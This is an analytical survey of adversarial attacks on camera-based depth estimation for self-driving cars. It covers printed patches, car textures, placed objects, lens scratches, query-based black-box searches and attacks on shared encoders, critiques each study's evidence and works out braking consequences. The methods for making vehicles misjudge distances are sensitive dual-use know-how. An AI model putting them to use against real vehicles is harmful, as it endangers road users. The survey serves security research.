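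They found it hard to shift a car sideways in the depth map, for example two metres to the left, which suggests a limit to what a patch can do. The patch would have to erase the car in one place and create its shape on the road next to it. But it can't change the pixels at the new position, and the skip connections still give the decoder accurate information about the empty road there. Wong and colleagues did move a cyclist sideways with a small perturbation, but it covered the whole image.

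*Beware of Road Markings* (NeurIPS 2024) reports the clearest case of a patch changing depth outside its own borders. The patch lies on the road and changes the predicted depth of obstacles, even though it shares no pixels with them. The paper also presents evidence that depth estimators rely on road regions when they predict how far away an obstacle is.

A patch's effect outside its own borders fits what van Dijk and de Croon found about the point where a car meets the ground. A network that locates an obstacle by its contact with the road has to use pixels outside the obstacle, and a pattern on the road can disturb those pixels. This reliance would make some patch positions much more effective than others. A patch just in front of a car could change the car's estimated depth considerably, while a patch of the same size on a distant wall might affect only the wall.

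## Do the errors survive in real scenes and reach driving decisions?

Most of the patches described so far existed only as pixels pasted into stored photographs. The printer, street lighting, lens, sensor and camera's image processing all change a real patch before it reaches the network. Even if the depth map is still wrong, a car does something dangerous only if later software acts on the error. Researchers have tested fairly often whether depth errors survive these physical changes, but rarely whether they affect driving decisions.

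### What happens to a pattern on the way to the camera

Faint perturbations of the whole image do not survive in real scenes. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *π-Jack*, point out that isolated systems and encryption make it difficult to alter an image inside the vehicle. (This is not the Zheng group that covered simulated vehicles with textures.) Putting the pattern in front of the camera doesn't help, because a passing cloud can change a road's appearance by much more than the pattern does. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise calls invisible perturbations ineffective in the physical world because of environmental variables.

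A patch can use much stronger contrasts, but it shrinks with distance. Suppose it is 55 cm wide and covers about a ninth of a car's rear. With the focal length of 720 pixels from the pinhole example, it is 57 pixels wide at 7 m and 11 pixels wide at 35 m. Monodepth2 works on images scaled to about half their original width, which reduces the patch to 29 and 6 pixels, so at 35 m any fine detail in the pattern has blurred away.

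Attackers prepare for changes in placement and lighting by averaging over random variations of both, a method known as expectation over transformation. In a digital test by Cheng and colleagues, the method raised the mean depth error by 41 per cent over distances from 7 to 35 m. Limits on printable colour seem to matter less. When Zheng and colleagues added a penalty that kept their texture close to ten chosen colours, the error in simulation fell only from 13.0 to 12.8 m.

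Simulated changes do not always match real ones. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) tested this by projecting computed patterns onto furniture in a 1:12 scale model of a room. A pattern optimised in a simulator made the right half of a locker vanish from the simulated depth map but had much less effect in the model room. The group then ran the search in the model room, projecting and photographing each candidate pattern and scoring it with the depth estimator. The resulting pattern was about as effective in the room as the first had been in simulation.

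The presence rate measures an attack's success. It is 1 if an object keeps its normal depth and 0 if its depth matches the background. On the small version of Depth Anything V2, the rate for a locker fell to 0.31. In the other tests, which used an older convolutional network trained on NYUv2, half of a gas stove and all of a sofa except one armrest disappeared from the depth map.

This is good evidence that a real camera doesn't protect a modern estimator, but the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Each pattern suited one object seen by one fixed camera. The search for the Depth Anything V2 pattern ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 candidates, or about 54,000 photographs, which an attacker could not take of a passing car. Kusakabe and colleagues describe their patterns as perceptible.

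### The 2022 road test

Cheng and colleagues tested a patch in traffic conditions. It covered a ninth of a real car's rear and imitated ordinary dirt or rust. They filmed the car on three routes, with and without the patch, and evaluated five frames per second. They then used PointPillars, a 3D object detector, to look for the car in the pseudo-LiDAR points computed from each depth map.

| Route | Depth error without patch | Depth error with patch | Car detected without patch | Car detected with patch |
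|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.3% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

The effect is large and appears on every route, under different lighting and with the car both turning and driving straight. The 1,278 frames with the patch cover just over four minutes, and frames a fifth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to three trials with one car than to 1,278 separate tests. The table also has no results for a car with a harmless sticker of the same size. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, random colours changed the predicted depth somewhat, but far too little to explain these results.

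The reference for the depth errors is less clear. The paper defines the error by comparing the same scene with and without the patch, but nobody can film the same scene both ways on a road. If the reference had been the clean prediction for the same frame, the error without the patch would have been zero, but it was 0.64 m.

In digital tests with the car 7 m away, the error was 16.8 m on Monodepth2, 15.2 m on Depthhints and 6.3 m on Manydepth. The road result is at the lower end of that range, but the distance on the road varied, so the difference between the road and digital results doesn't measure how much printing and filming weakened the patch. A separate digital test varied the distance from 7 to 35 m and moved the car up to a metre to either side. The error on Monodepth2 stayed above 3 m throughout and was larger when the car was closer, which is worse for a driver because there is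 less room to correct for it.

### Six metres as time

A distance error is easier to judge after dividing it by the speed at which the gap closes. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m per second, so if the obstacle is standing still, an error of 6 m amounts to

6 / 13.9 ≈ 0.43 s

and the average of 7.77 m on the three routes amounts to 0.56 s.

A 0.43 s delay in braking can cause a collision. If the car brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it needs 13.8 m to stop. If its software is supposed to start braking 16 m from the obstacle but overestimates the distance by 6 m, it starts at 10 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h.

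In moving traffic, the same error mostly reduces the safety margin. A car that keeps a two-second gap at 50 km/h drives 27.8 m behind the one in front. If it overestimates that distance by 6 m, it settles at 21.8 m, a gap of 1.6 seconds. Both examples assume the error stays constant and nothing else on the car measures the distance. In the road test, the detector usually missed the car, which could be worse than misplacing it by 6 m.

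### Other viewpoints and bad weather

A patch on the rear of a car is hard to see from the side. 3D²Fool, by Zheng and colleagues, covers the whole body with a texture. They tested it on 6,124 images from the driving simulator CARLA, taken from all around the vehicles at distances of 3 to 15 m. With the camera pointed roughly at the side of a vehicle, the texture changed Monodepth2's depth estimates by more than 20 m on average. The change was smaller from directions where the bodywork slopes steeply or little of the texture is visible. Most of the attacks they compared, including older ones, had less effect beyond about 9 m.

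The texture's effect was only 3.9 per cent weaker in bright sun and 3.4 per cent weaker in rain than under cloud. For the patch from *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, the reductions were 19.1 and 6.7 per cent. Fog made the attacks stronger, but Zheng and colleagues note that fog disturbs Monodepth2 even without an attack, so the texture causes only part of the error in fog.

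The choice of network mattered much more than the weather. The mean change was 12.75 m on Monodepth2 and 10.31 m on Depthhints, but only 6.78 m on Manydepth and 2.24 m on Robustdepth, which was trained on images with simulated bad weather. The same texture also worked on other shapes, changing Monodepth2's depth estimates by 15.1 m for a bus, 14.1 m for a truck and 8.4 m for a pedestrian.

The range of distances is a limitation. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in one second and brakes as in the example above needs about 28 m to stop. An attack that works only within 15 m would matter mainly in slow traffic, or if the car had also failed to detect the obstacle earlier.

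The physical test was much smaller than the simulation. Zheng and colleagues put the texture on a 1:24 model of a Tesla, took 300 phone photographs of it indoors and outdoors, and ran Monodepth2 on them. The mean change in estimated depth was 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, compared with 1.1 m and 1.2 m for the model car without the texture.

A camera half a metre from the model car has the same view as one 12 m from a full-sized car, and the network, trained only on street scenes, predicts depths as if the scene were a real street. The "error of over 10 meters" in the abstract is therefore a distance at street scale, not one measurable in the room. The test shows that the texture still works after printing and photographing, but gives little evidence about the effects of haze, reflections on real car paint or the vibration of a moving camera.

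### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

Patches and textures look odd, so somebody may remove them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues instead used everyday objects such as grass, poles and traffic signs, and computed where an object would most disturb the predicted depth of something else in the scene. In one example, a clump of grass changes the estimated distance of a tree.

The method relies on perspective, the way shapes and textures change with distance. To find out what Monodepth2 uses, the group calculated how strongly each pixel in a street scene influenced the depth of a chosen object. The pavement and the distant trees along the horizon had the most influence on the depth of a road sign, while the road and a building beside it had the most influence on the depth of a car. This fits the earlier finding that the network needs the area around an object to place it. The group explains the attack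 by saying that the network links the added object to a similar-looking object at a different distance, and so assigns the wrong depth to that similar-looking object. This is plausible, but the influence maps only locate the important pixels, and they would look the same if the added object disturbed the network in some other way.

The abstract reports that the objects increased the mean depth error by over 14 m. An object with ordinary colours is more practical than a computed pattern because printing cannot spoil it and changes in lighting affect it no more than its surroundings. Unlike a patch on a vehicle, the object stays in one place, so it can affect only cars that pass there with the chosen target in view.

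Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, combine the two approaches. They first rank the regions of a scene by how far a small change in each one moves the predicted depth of a target. An image generator then fills one of the best regions with a natural-looking object, and the gradient of the depth estimator steers the generator towards shapes and colours that cause an error. The goal is a squared difference,

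(attacked depth − λ × clean depth)²

over the target's pixels, where λ sets how far the depth should move. With λ = 1.5, for instance, the lowest value would place a car at 20 m at 30 m.

Increasing the depth error too aggressively makes the generator produce unrecognizable images, so Chen and colleagues adjust each step to fit what the generator has learned about natural images. They report large depth errors in digital tests and with printed objects in real scenes, and claim that their attack clearly outperforms earlier ones. Their results mainly add evidence about concealment, since earlier work had already shown that printed patterns can change a target's estimated depth.

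### A scratch on the lens

All these attacks change something the camera looks at. SLASH, the attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses small scratches on the camera's lens or protective cover. The scratches have no noticeable effect in most light. But when a bright, compact light such as a headlight or a reflection of the sun hits them, they produce a streak across the image, and the depth estimator treats the streak as part of the scene. The attacker needs only brief access to the camera and doesn't have to do anything afterward.

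The digital tests added simulated streaks to images from nuScenes, a driving dataset with LiDAR measurements. The table gives the average change in the target vehicle's predicted distance, as a percentage of the true distance. The first column of results is for random scratches, and the other two are for scratches designed to make vehicles look nearer or farther.

| Network | Time | Random | Nearer | Farther |
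|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | day | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| Monodepth2 | night | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | day | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | night | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | day | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | night | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

On Monodepth2 at night, random scratches made vehicles seem closer, and the shift was almost as large as the one caused by scratches designed to make them seem farther away. Ordinary wear could therefore cause errors of several per cent without any attacker.

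He and colleagues tested these scratches on the same short sequences they had computed them for. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect. An attacker who doesn't know what the camera will encounter should expect a result in that range.

The physical tests are better controlled than the others here. Two synchronised cameras recorded a white SUV driving towards them, one through a clean cover and one through a scratched cover. The scratches shifted the estimated distance most when the SUV was 15 to 30 m away. In the strongest case, the md4all network placed the SUV at 26 m through the scratched cover and 20 m through the clean one. The difference is again 6 m, which takes 0.43 s to cover at 50 km/h. He et al. put the shifts at about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night.

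With clean covers on both cameras, the predictions at night still differed by 3.3 per cent for md4all and 5.7 per cent for OVM3D, a 3D detector. With the scratched cover but the SUV's lights off, the average change was only 0.1 and −1.6 per cent, respectively. These controls make it fairly certain that the streak causes most of the shift. The night-time figures could still be off by a few per cent, an error that He and colleagues acknowledge they cannot remove.

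The group compares its results with the depth shifts in earlier physical tests, which were about 10.1 m for *π-Jack*, 10.4 m for 3D²Fool and 2.7 m for an attack with an extra lens in front of the camera. It presents the comparison only as an order of magnitude, which is sensible because the 3D²Fool figure comes from the toy car.

Unlike a patch, the scratches work only with a suitable light, and they stop working if too many lights produce streaks at once. He and colleagues tested only exposed cameras and cameras with their own covers. Many driving cameras sit behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens, and in the group's calculations the length of the streak depended strongly on that distance.

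### From the depth map to the brakes

In a simple driving system, a detector finds objects in the depth map or the image, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller brakes or steers. An error can shrink or grow at each stage. These are the furthest points that the main studies reached:

| Study | Physical test | Furthest stage tested | Other sensors |
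|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | real car on three routes | 3D detection from the depth map | none |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1:24 model car | depth map | none |
| *π-Jack* | real street scenes | lane changes, braking and collisions, in simulation | attack assumes cameras only |
| Kusakabe and colleagues | 1:12 model room | depth map | none |
| He and colleagues | real car approaching fixed cameras | 3D detection from the image | second camera, in one test |
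| Zhang and colleagues | 1:30 model car | 2D detection from the image | none |

A missed car can be attributed to wrong depth only if the detector works from the depth map, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' road test. He and colleagues tested three 3D detectors that work directly from the photograph. The streaks changed these detectors' distance estimates by at most 8.5 per cent, much less than they changed the depth estimators' results. They made the detectors miss 5 to 8 per cent of the vehicles by day and fewer than 1 per cent at night. He and colleagues think the detectors are less affected because they also use the typical size of each kind of object.

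Misleading a depth network and an object detector at once would be more serious, since a car might otherwise use one to check the other. *BiTAA*, the altered 3D object by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to do this. It greatly impaired detection. Mean average precision, a standard score for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects, fell from 74.7 to 15.0 per cent according to the paper's table, or to 6.05 per cent according to its text. The effect on depth was small, with AbsRel rising by 6 per cent, from 0.1878 to 0.1989.

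*BiTAA*'s other depth results are hard to reconcile with this one. In a separate test, a version of the attack aimed only at detectors raised AbsRel by 17 per cent on average, almost three times as much as the version aimed at both tasks. Attacks aimed only at depth reduced detection by an average of 5.6 per cent. In the physical test, which showed a toy car from four angles, the detector called the car an umbrella or a sink in some views, but the paper doesn't report depth errors for this test. *BiTAA* is therefore strong evidence that detectors can be fooled, but weak evidence that one object can fool both a detector and a depth estimator.

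None of the results in the table were measured with a tracker. Tracking could help, because a car that was visible a moment ago is usually still there. If a detector finds the car in 5.16 per cent of frames and those frames are evenly spaced, 19 frames pass between detections. At five frames per second that is nearly four seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 54 m. Few trackers could safely bridge that gap. The detections may have come in clusters, though, and a tracker that picked up the car in one cluster would do better than this estimate suggests.

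The only evidence about planning and braking comes from simulation. Zheng, Hu and colleagues report that *π-Jack* caused faulty lane changes, sudden braking and life-threatening collisions in a simulation of the whole driving system. This shows that an error in the depth map can cause a crash if the software relies on the map. How often that would happen in a real car depends on how much weight its planner gives the depth map relative to its other inputs, and a simulation has to assume that weighting.

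The direction of the error also determines what kind of accident is likely. Most of these attacks make an obstacle look too far away, so the car brakes late. An obstacle that looks too near could make the car brake for no reason and be hit from behind. In an extreme case of the second kind, He and colleagues scratched only one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera, and it reported a surface about 2 m away where the nearest real one was at 21 m. A system that relied on this reading would have to brake at once.

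### What about cars on sale?

Of the systems tested, the stereo camera is the closest to a commercial driving product, but it isn't a car. Cheng and colleagues used a real vehicle but ran published research networks on the video. Zheng and colleagues, Kusakabe and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues also measured depth errors on research networks, and none of the five groups tested the driving software of a production vehicle.

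The papers often mention Tesla to connect attacks on single-image depth networks to real driving systems. Chen et al. call single-image depth a core component of the company's perception software, a stronger claim than the one on Tesla's own recruitment page. A patch that defeats Monodepth2 in one image might have no effect on software that combines images from several cameras over time, or it might work just as well. LiDAR or radar, in cars that have it, adds further uncertainty. He et al. expect the effect of a scratch to depend on how much weight the system gives to the camera, but did not test this.

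The collisions in *π-Jack* are simulated, and the other errors come from tests that the researchers set up themselves. None of these results is a documented attack on a depth estimator in ordinary traffic, but they don't rule one out. Some attacks would be hard to recognise afterwards. A patch that looks like rust can be peeled off, and an investigator who found a scratched lens would have little reason to suspect anything but wear.

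## Can an attacker succeed without access to the network?

Nearly all the attacks described so far were white-box, meaning that the attacker had access to the network's weights, but manufacturers usually keep these secret. An outsider has two options. The first is to develop the attack on a substitute network, often a public one, and then use it on the target, which requires no contact with the target beforehand. The second is to send the target many slightly different images and work out from the returned depth maps which changes increase the error, which can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

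### Attacks computed on another network

Mathew and colleagues tested universal perturbations and patches from each of their self-supervised networks on the others. (They give no transfer results for B2F's patch.) The perturbations had a budget of 0.05, and the patches covered about 1.1 per cent of the image. The table gives the percentage rise in RMSE on KITTI:

| Target network | Its own perturbation | Perturbations from other networks | Its own patch | Patches from other networks |
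|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 35 | 2–11 | 43 | 1–23 |
| DDVO | 100 | 5–17 | 26 | 2–8 |
| B2F | 31 | 8–18 | 18 | 5–11 |
| SCSFM | 25 | 4–15 | 37 | 0–27 |
| Monodepth | 31 | 2–7 | 20 | 6–19 |
| Monodepth2 | 101 | 7–18 | 13 | 11–13 |

(The 26 for DDVO and the 6 for Monodepth come from the paper's RMSE values, which don't match its printed percentages.)

Perturbations transferred from another network raised RMSE by 2 to 18 per cent, compared with 25 to 101 per cent for perturbations computed on the target itself. The paper calls this a successful black-box attack on every network, but increases of 2 or 3 per cent are weak support for that claim. The paper includes no control with random noise of the same strength, and changing pixel values by 13 levels might raise the error by a few per cent whatever the pattern.

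The larger entries probably reflect real transfer, and the percentages understate it. SFM's perturbation raised Monodepth2's RMSE from 4.91 to 5.79 m. Subtracting the squared clean error, as before, leaves about 3.1 m due to the attack, compared with 8.5 m for Monodepth2's own perturbation, so the transferred perturbation was about a third as strong.

Patches seem to transfer better. Patches from four other networks raised Monodepth2's RMSE almost as much as its own patch did. They raised its AbsRel by only 2 to 6 per cent, against 18 per cent for its own patch, so much of the extra error may lie on distant pixels. The choice of substitute network also matters. Three of the patches raised SCSFM's RMSE by 26 or 27 per cent, while Monodepth2's patch had no effect on it.

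Mathew and colleagues also pasted patches computed on KITTI images into street scenes from Cityscapes. This tests whether an attacker needs images like the victim's, not whether the attacker needs the victim's network. They show visibly damaged depth maps but give no error values. Their conclusion that public data is enough to attack "almost any related models" is much broader than a few example images can support.

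### Why damage can transfer when a chosen depth map does not

Wong and colleagues had much less success with transfer. They computed perturbations that made Monodepth, Monodepth2 or PackNet predict a whole scene as nearer or farther, then tested them on the other networks. Overall, the perturbations did not transfer. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar designs, transfer got worse as the allowed perturbation size grew. They suggest that larger perturbations fit one network too closely.

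The two results are easier to reconcile with the linear formula for small perturbations. The best perturbation for network A follows the signs of A's gradients. On network B, each change helps the attacker if B's gradient has the same sign and works against the attacker if it has the opposite sign. Suppose the signs agree for a share s of the values, regardless of how large the gradients are. The effect on B is then

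(2s − 1) × the effect of B's own best perturbation

Some damage carries over even when two networks are only slightly alike. If 55 per cent of the signs agree, the effect on B is a tenth of the full effect. In the earlier example, that is 0.74 m instead of 7.4 m, compared with 0.01 m for random noise.

Those 0.74 m count as success for an untargeted attack whichever way the depth moves, but a targeted attack has to move the depth towards a chosen map. If the goal is a scene 10 per cent farther away and the transferred perturbation moves it by 1 per cent, the error against the target falls only from 0.091 to 0.082, which looks like failure by Wong and colleagues' measure. The task is harder still if the false depth map contains detail. To erase a pedestrian, the perturbation has to change the new network's depth predictions for the person's pixels without changing those for the road beside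 them.

Attackers who use lens scratches lose control in a similar way. He and colleagues optimised scratches for one depth network and applied them to another, using night-time scenes from nuScenes. Scratches designed for md4all shifted Monodepth2's distance estimates by −19.1 per cent, and those designed for DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's by −23.7 per cent. These shifts are large, but random scratches also shifted Monodepth2's night-time estimates by −7.8 per cent. In these transfer tests, the scratches increased DCPI-Depth's estimates of the distance to vehicles and reduced those of the other two networks. The direction of the shift seems to have depended more on the target network than on the one used to design the scratches.

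Having a target may not be the only reason the two 2020 studies differ. Mathew and colleagues optimised each pattern over thousands of images, which probably keeps it from relying on features specific to one photograph. Wong and colleagues optimised each perturbation for 500 steps on a single image and used smaller budgets, up to 0.02. Computing both kinds of perturbation on the same networks with the same budget would separate these effects.

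Wong and colleagues fooled two networks at once by optimising one perturbation for Monodepth and Monodepth2 together. At every budget they tried, it worked on each network as well as a perturbation made for that network alone. Adding together two separate perturbations, one made for each network, also worked at the smallest budget, 0.002, but less well at larger ones. They suggest that an attacker who does not know the target network could compute a perturbation on several likely ones.

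That suggestion is untested. The search for the joint perturbation used the weights of both networks that it fooled, and the experiment didn't test the perturbation on a third network. Yamanaka and colleagues' results are some evidence against the suggestion, since optimising a patch for two networks made it weaker on the more resistant one.

### Finding a patch by trial and error

An attacker who can query the target network doesn't need a substitute. In principle, they could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time, submitting the image, and seeing how the predicted depth changes. A patch of 80 by 80 pixels has 19,200 colour values, so each estimate would take 19,200 queries, and an attack needs many estimates.

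Random patterns are more efficient. The attacker adds a pattern δ, in which every value is randomly +ε or −ε, and records the change in error, Δ. For small changes,

Δ ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₘδₘ

Multiplying Δ by δ₁ and averaging over many patterns leaves ε²g₁, because the other terms are positive as often as negative and cancel out. The same queries therefore give an estimate for every value at once. These estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of values. For a fixed number of queries, limiting the search to a fortieth of the patch makes the estimated direction roughly six times better aligned with the true one.

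Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the attack in *BadPart* around this idea. Their program selects a small square inside the patch, uses random patterns to estimate a useful change, applies it, and moves to another square when progress stops. It gives priority to squares where the depth error is already large, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. On Monodepth2, choosing squares this way helped more than either of the two other refinements they tested.

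They tested four depth estimators trained on KITTI, with the patch at the centre of the image. The error is the difference in metres between the predictions for the computed patch and for a plain black one, averaged over the patch's own area. These are the results for a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, after at most a million queries:

| Network | Earlier random-search method | *BadPart* | Full access to the weights |
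|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 56.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Depthhints | 21.2 | 71.1 | 89.5 |
| SQLDepth | 28.6 | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| PlaneDepth | 4.1 | 48.2 | 90.1 |

Keeping the weights secret reduced the error by only 11 to 21 per cent from the white-box level for three of the networks, and by about half for PlaneDepth. These errors are much larger than those in the transfer results, but they can't be compared directly because Mathew and colleagues measured RMSE over the whole image. *BadPart* doesn't measure whether the patch would also change the estimated depth of a car around it.

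The damage depends heavily on the number of queries. With a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, the error on Monodepth2 was 2.4 m after 10,000 queries, 19.4 m after 50,000 and 66 m after 300,000. Those patches work on scenes that weren't used in the search. For a single known image, 50,000 queries produced an error of 51 m. The attack was harder when the patch could appear anywhere in the image, with an error on Depthhints of 47 m after a million queries, compared with about 70 m for a patch at the centre.

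Cheng and colleagues computed a patch on nuScenes images and tested it on KITTI scenes. After 300,000 queries, it caused an error of 78 m on Monodepth2, compared with 66 m for a patch computed on KITTI itself. In the other direction, KITTI patches worked about equally well on 20 nuScenes images. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need the network's training images, at least when both datasets show roads.

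### From a portrait service to a vehicle

The group also attacked a network it could not inspect, a Google online service that estimates depth in portrait photographs. In less than four hours, the group used ten portraits and 50,000 queries to compute a patch covering about 2 per cent of the image. The patch reduced the estimated distance of the area it covered by 43.5 per cent.

The paper gives the distances as 0.431 and 0.243 cm, which are too small to be real distances between a camera and a face. They are presumably values on the service's own scale. If that scale has an arbitrary offset, the percentage doesn't translate into a physical distance either, but it still shows that the patch changed the output considerably.

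The Google test is good evidence that keeping a depth network's weights secret doesn't protect it if outsiders can submit images and read the complete depth map. A car doesn't normally allow either. *BadPart* cites a 2021 news report about a hacker who displayed the output of Tesla's depth network, so a determined owner may be able to read the depth map. The owner would still need a way to submit 50,000 chosen images. Someone who could see only whether the car braked would learn far less from each attempt.

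Still, this kind of access to one car might be enough to threaten others running the same software, because a universal patch requires no more queries once the attacker has found it.

The patch would also have to survive printing and filming. *BadPart* inserted the pixels digitally in all its tests, and in 2024 the group described query-based physical attacks as an unsolved problem. Kusakabe and colleagues have since solved part of it with a projector search in the model room that used only the estimator's output, without gradients. Their search took about as many photographs as the Google test took queries, but the scene was motionless.

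### When the encoder is public

Foundation depth models often allow a gray-box attack. Their developers often start with a large encoder that anyone can download and add a smaller part, called a head, that turns the encoder's features into depth. An attacker who guesses the right encoder has most of the weights, even if the head is secret.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested attacks that use only the encoder. If z₀ is the encoder's features for the original image, z those for the attacked image and μ the average features over many images, the attack minimises

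cosine similarity of (z − μ) and (z₀ − μ)

This turns the features away from their original direction without using any information about what the head does with them. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders give every image a large common component, which would otherwise make even unrelated images look similar.

On a small version of DINOv2, such perturbations cut classification accuracy from 96.3 to 0.1 per cent and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack that also used the segmentation head lowered the segmentation score to 9.2, so knowing the head hardly helped. The perturbations were faint (PSNR of 40 dB). Pulfer and colleagues name depth estimation as a use of these encoders but did not test it. Segmentation is the closest substitute among their tasks because it also needs a correct output at each pixel.

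*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) includes depth estimation. Its attack also disturbs the encoder's attention weights. It multiplies each clean weight by its attacked counterpart and minimises the sum of the products. If a tile gives 90 per cent of its attention to one tile and 10 per cent to another in the clean image, an attack that swaps the two lowers the sum from 0.82 to 0.18. Silva and colleagues report that the attack damages depth estimation without using the depth head, and that disrupting attention works better against depth and segmentation than disrupting the final features.

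*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared encoder as a single point of failure. With a budget of only 3 levels, its attack raised the RMSE of a DINOv2-based depth estimator on NYUv2 from 0.55 to 6.41 m. The attack maximised the depth error directly and had full access to the head, so the result shows how much damage can pass through this encoder, but not how much an attacker without the head could do. The segmentation result suggests that such an attacker could do almost as much damage.

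An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder will probably fail. Pulfer and colleagues tried attacks across 18 encoders and found that transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. Stronger perturbations and a better search improved transfer. At 32 dB, an ordinary iterative attack computed on the encoder iBOT left DINOv2 85.5 per cent accurate, while a method that averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image reduced its accuracy to 39.2 per cent.

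Further training of the encoder can also protect it from attacks built on the public model. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images using the public version of DINOv2 and tested them on versions adapted to a classification task. Accuracy under attack was only 10.4 per cent after adaptation with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It was 92.4 per cent after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

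If depth estimators behave the same way, the risk depends on how their developers used the public encoder. Depth Anything started from DINOv2 but continued to train the encoder, so adversarial images computed on the original DINOv2 may have little effect on it. But Depth Anything's own weights are also public, so a product that uses them unchanged, or adapts them only with LoRA, could be vulnerable to an attack computed on a downloaded copy.

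## Which depth estimators are most and least affected?

No depth estimator has been the most resistant in every test. A network can rank first under one attack and last under another, and the ranking can also change with the error measure. Transformers have held up somewhat better than convolutional networks against faint perturbations, though not clearly against patches. There is hardly any evidence on how most current foundation models perform under attack.

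### Six networks and six different rankings

Mathew and colleagues attacked their six self-supervised networks under one protocol, so the results should be easy to rank. The table gives the percentage rise in error under the patch covering 1.1 per cent of the image and under two perturbations with a budget of 0.05.

| Network | Patch, RMSE | Patch, AbsRel | Universal, RMSE | Universal, AbsRel | FGSM, RMSE | FGSM, AbsRel |
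|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 43 | 25 | 35 | 52 | 11 | 16 |
| DDVO | 26 | 6 | 100 | 284 | 14 | 19 |
| B2F | 18 | 16 | 31 | 63 | 16 | 41 |
| SCSFM | 37 | 38 | 25 | 43 | 7 | 34 |
| Monodepth | 20 | 17 | 31 | 64 | 15 | 35 |
| Monodepth2 | 13 | 18 | 101 | 152 | 26 | 52 |

No two columns rank the networks in the same order. In RMSE, Monodepth2 was the least affected by the patch and the most affected by both perturbations. In AbsRel, DDVO was the least affected by the patch and by far the most affected by the universal perturbation. SCSFM, in contrast, had large errors under the patch and the smallest errors under the universal perturbation. In RMSE, the rank correlation between the patch and the universal perturbation is about −0.3, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. With only six networks, this isn't evidence that the two orders are really opposed, but it doesn't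 support a general ranking either.

The ranking also depends on patch size. SFM had the smallest rise in RMSE of all six networks with the 50-by-50 patch, at 7 per cent, and the second largest with the 100-by-100 patch, at 50 per cent. Much of that change came between the two smallest patches, 50 and 60 pixels wide. The area grew by 44 per cent, but the added squared error quadrupled. The search for an effective 50-by-50 patch may have gone badly. Mathew and colleagues report one result per network and size, so their results don't show how much the errors would vary if they repeated the search.

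A depth estimator could resist small perturbations well and patches poorly, or the reverse, because the two attacks work differently. A perturbation adds up tiny effects from the whole image, while the damage from a patch depends on how the network passes a strong local disturbance to its surroundings.

The ranking can also depend on the attacker's access to the network. In *BadPart*, Cheng and colleagues used patches covering 2 per cent of the image. In white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, the patches caused errors of about 90 m on PlaneDepth, Monodepth2 and Depthhints. When the attacker could only query the network, the error was still 90 m on Monodepth2 but 47 m on PlaneDepth, the lowest of the four networks tested. The white-box errors on Monodepth2 and Depthhints hardly rose with a larger patch, so the predictions may have reached the greatest distance these networks can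 output. If so, the white-box test can't show which of them is more vulnerable.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

*Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion* (2023) has the most careful comparison of the two architectures. The researchers used one network for depth and another for camera motion, each either convolutional or a transformer. They trained all four combinations on KITTI video with self-supervision, three times each. The convolutional depth network was Monodepth2 with a ResNet-101 encoder, and the transformer combined a DeiT-base encoder with a decoder adapted from DPT. On clean images, the all-convolutional and all-transformer pairs were about equally accurate, with RMSEs of 4.87 and 4.77 m.

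Under PGD, the transformers did better on KITTI, where the results appear only as plots. For DDAD, a driving dataset with depths up to 250 m, the paper also gives the mean RMSE in metres:

| Budget in levels | All convolutional | All transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.30 | 13.20 |
| 1 | 14.06 | 13.43 |
| 2 | 14.75 | 13.72 |
| 4 | 16.01 | 14.29 |
| 8 | 19.24 | 15.55 |
| 16 | 22.38 | 18.38 |

At every budget, the transformer's error is below the convolutional network's error at half that budget. An attacker can still do the same damage to the transformer, but needs more than twice the budget. The transformers also did better against targeted attacks designed to flip the depth map horizontally or vertically.

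The paper attributes the advantage to attention, which lets a transformer use the context of the whole scene to correct a local disturbance. This would make sense for a patch, but a PGD perturbation covers the whole image and leaves no undisturbed context. The two depth networks' different decoders could also matter, as could their size, since DeiT-base has roughly twice as many parameters as ResNet-101.

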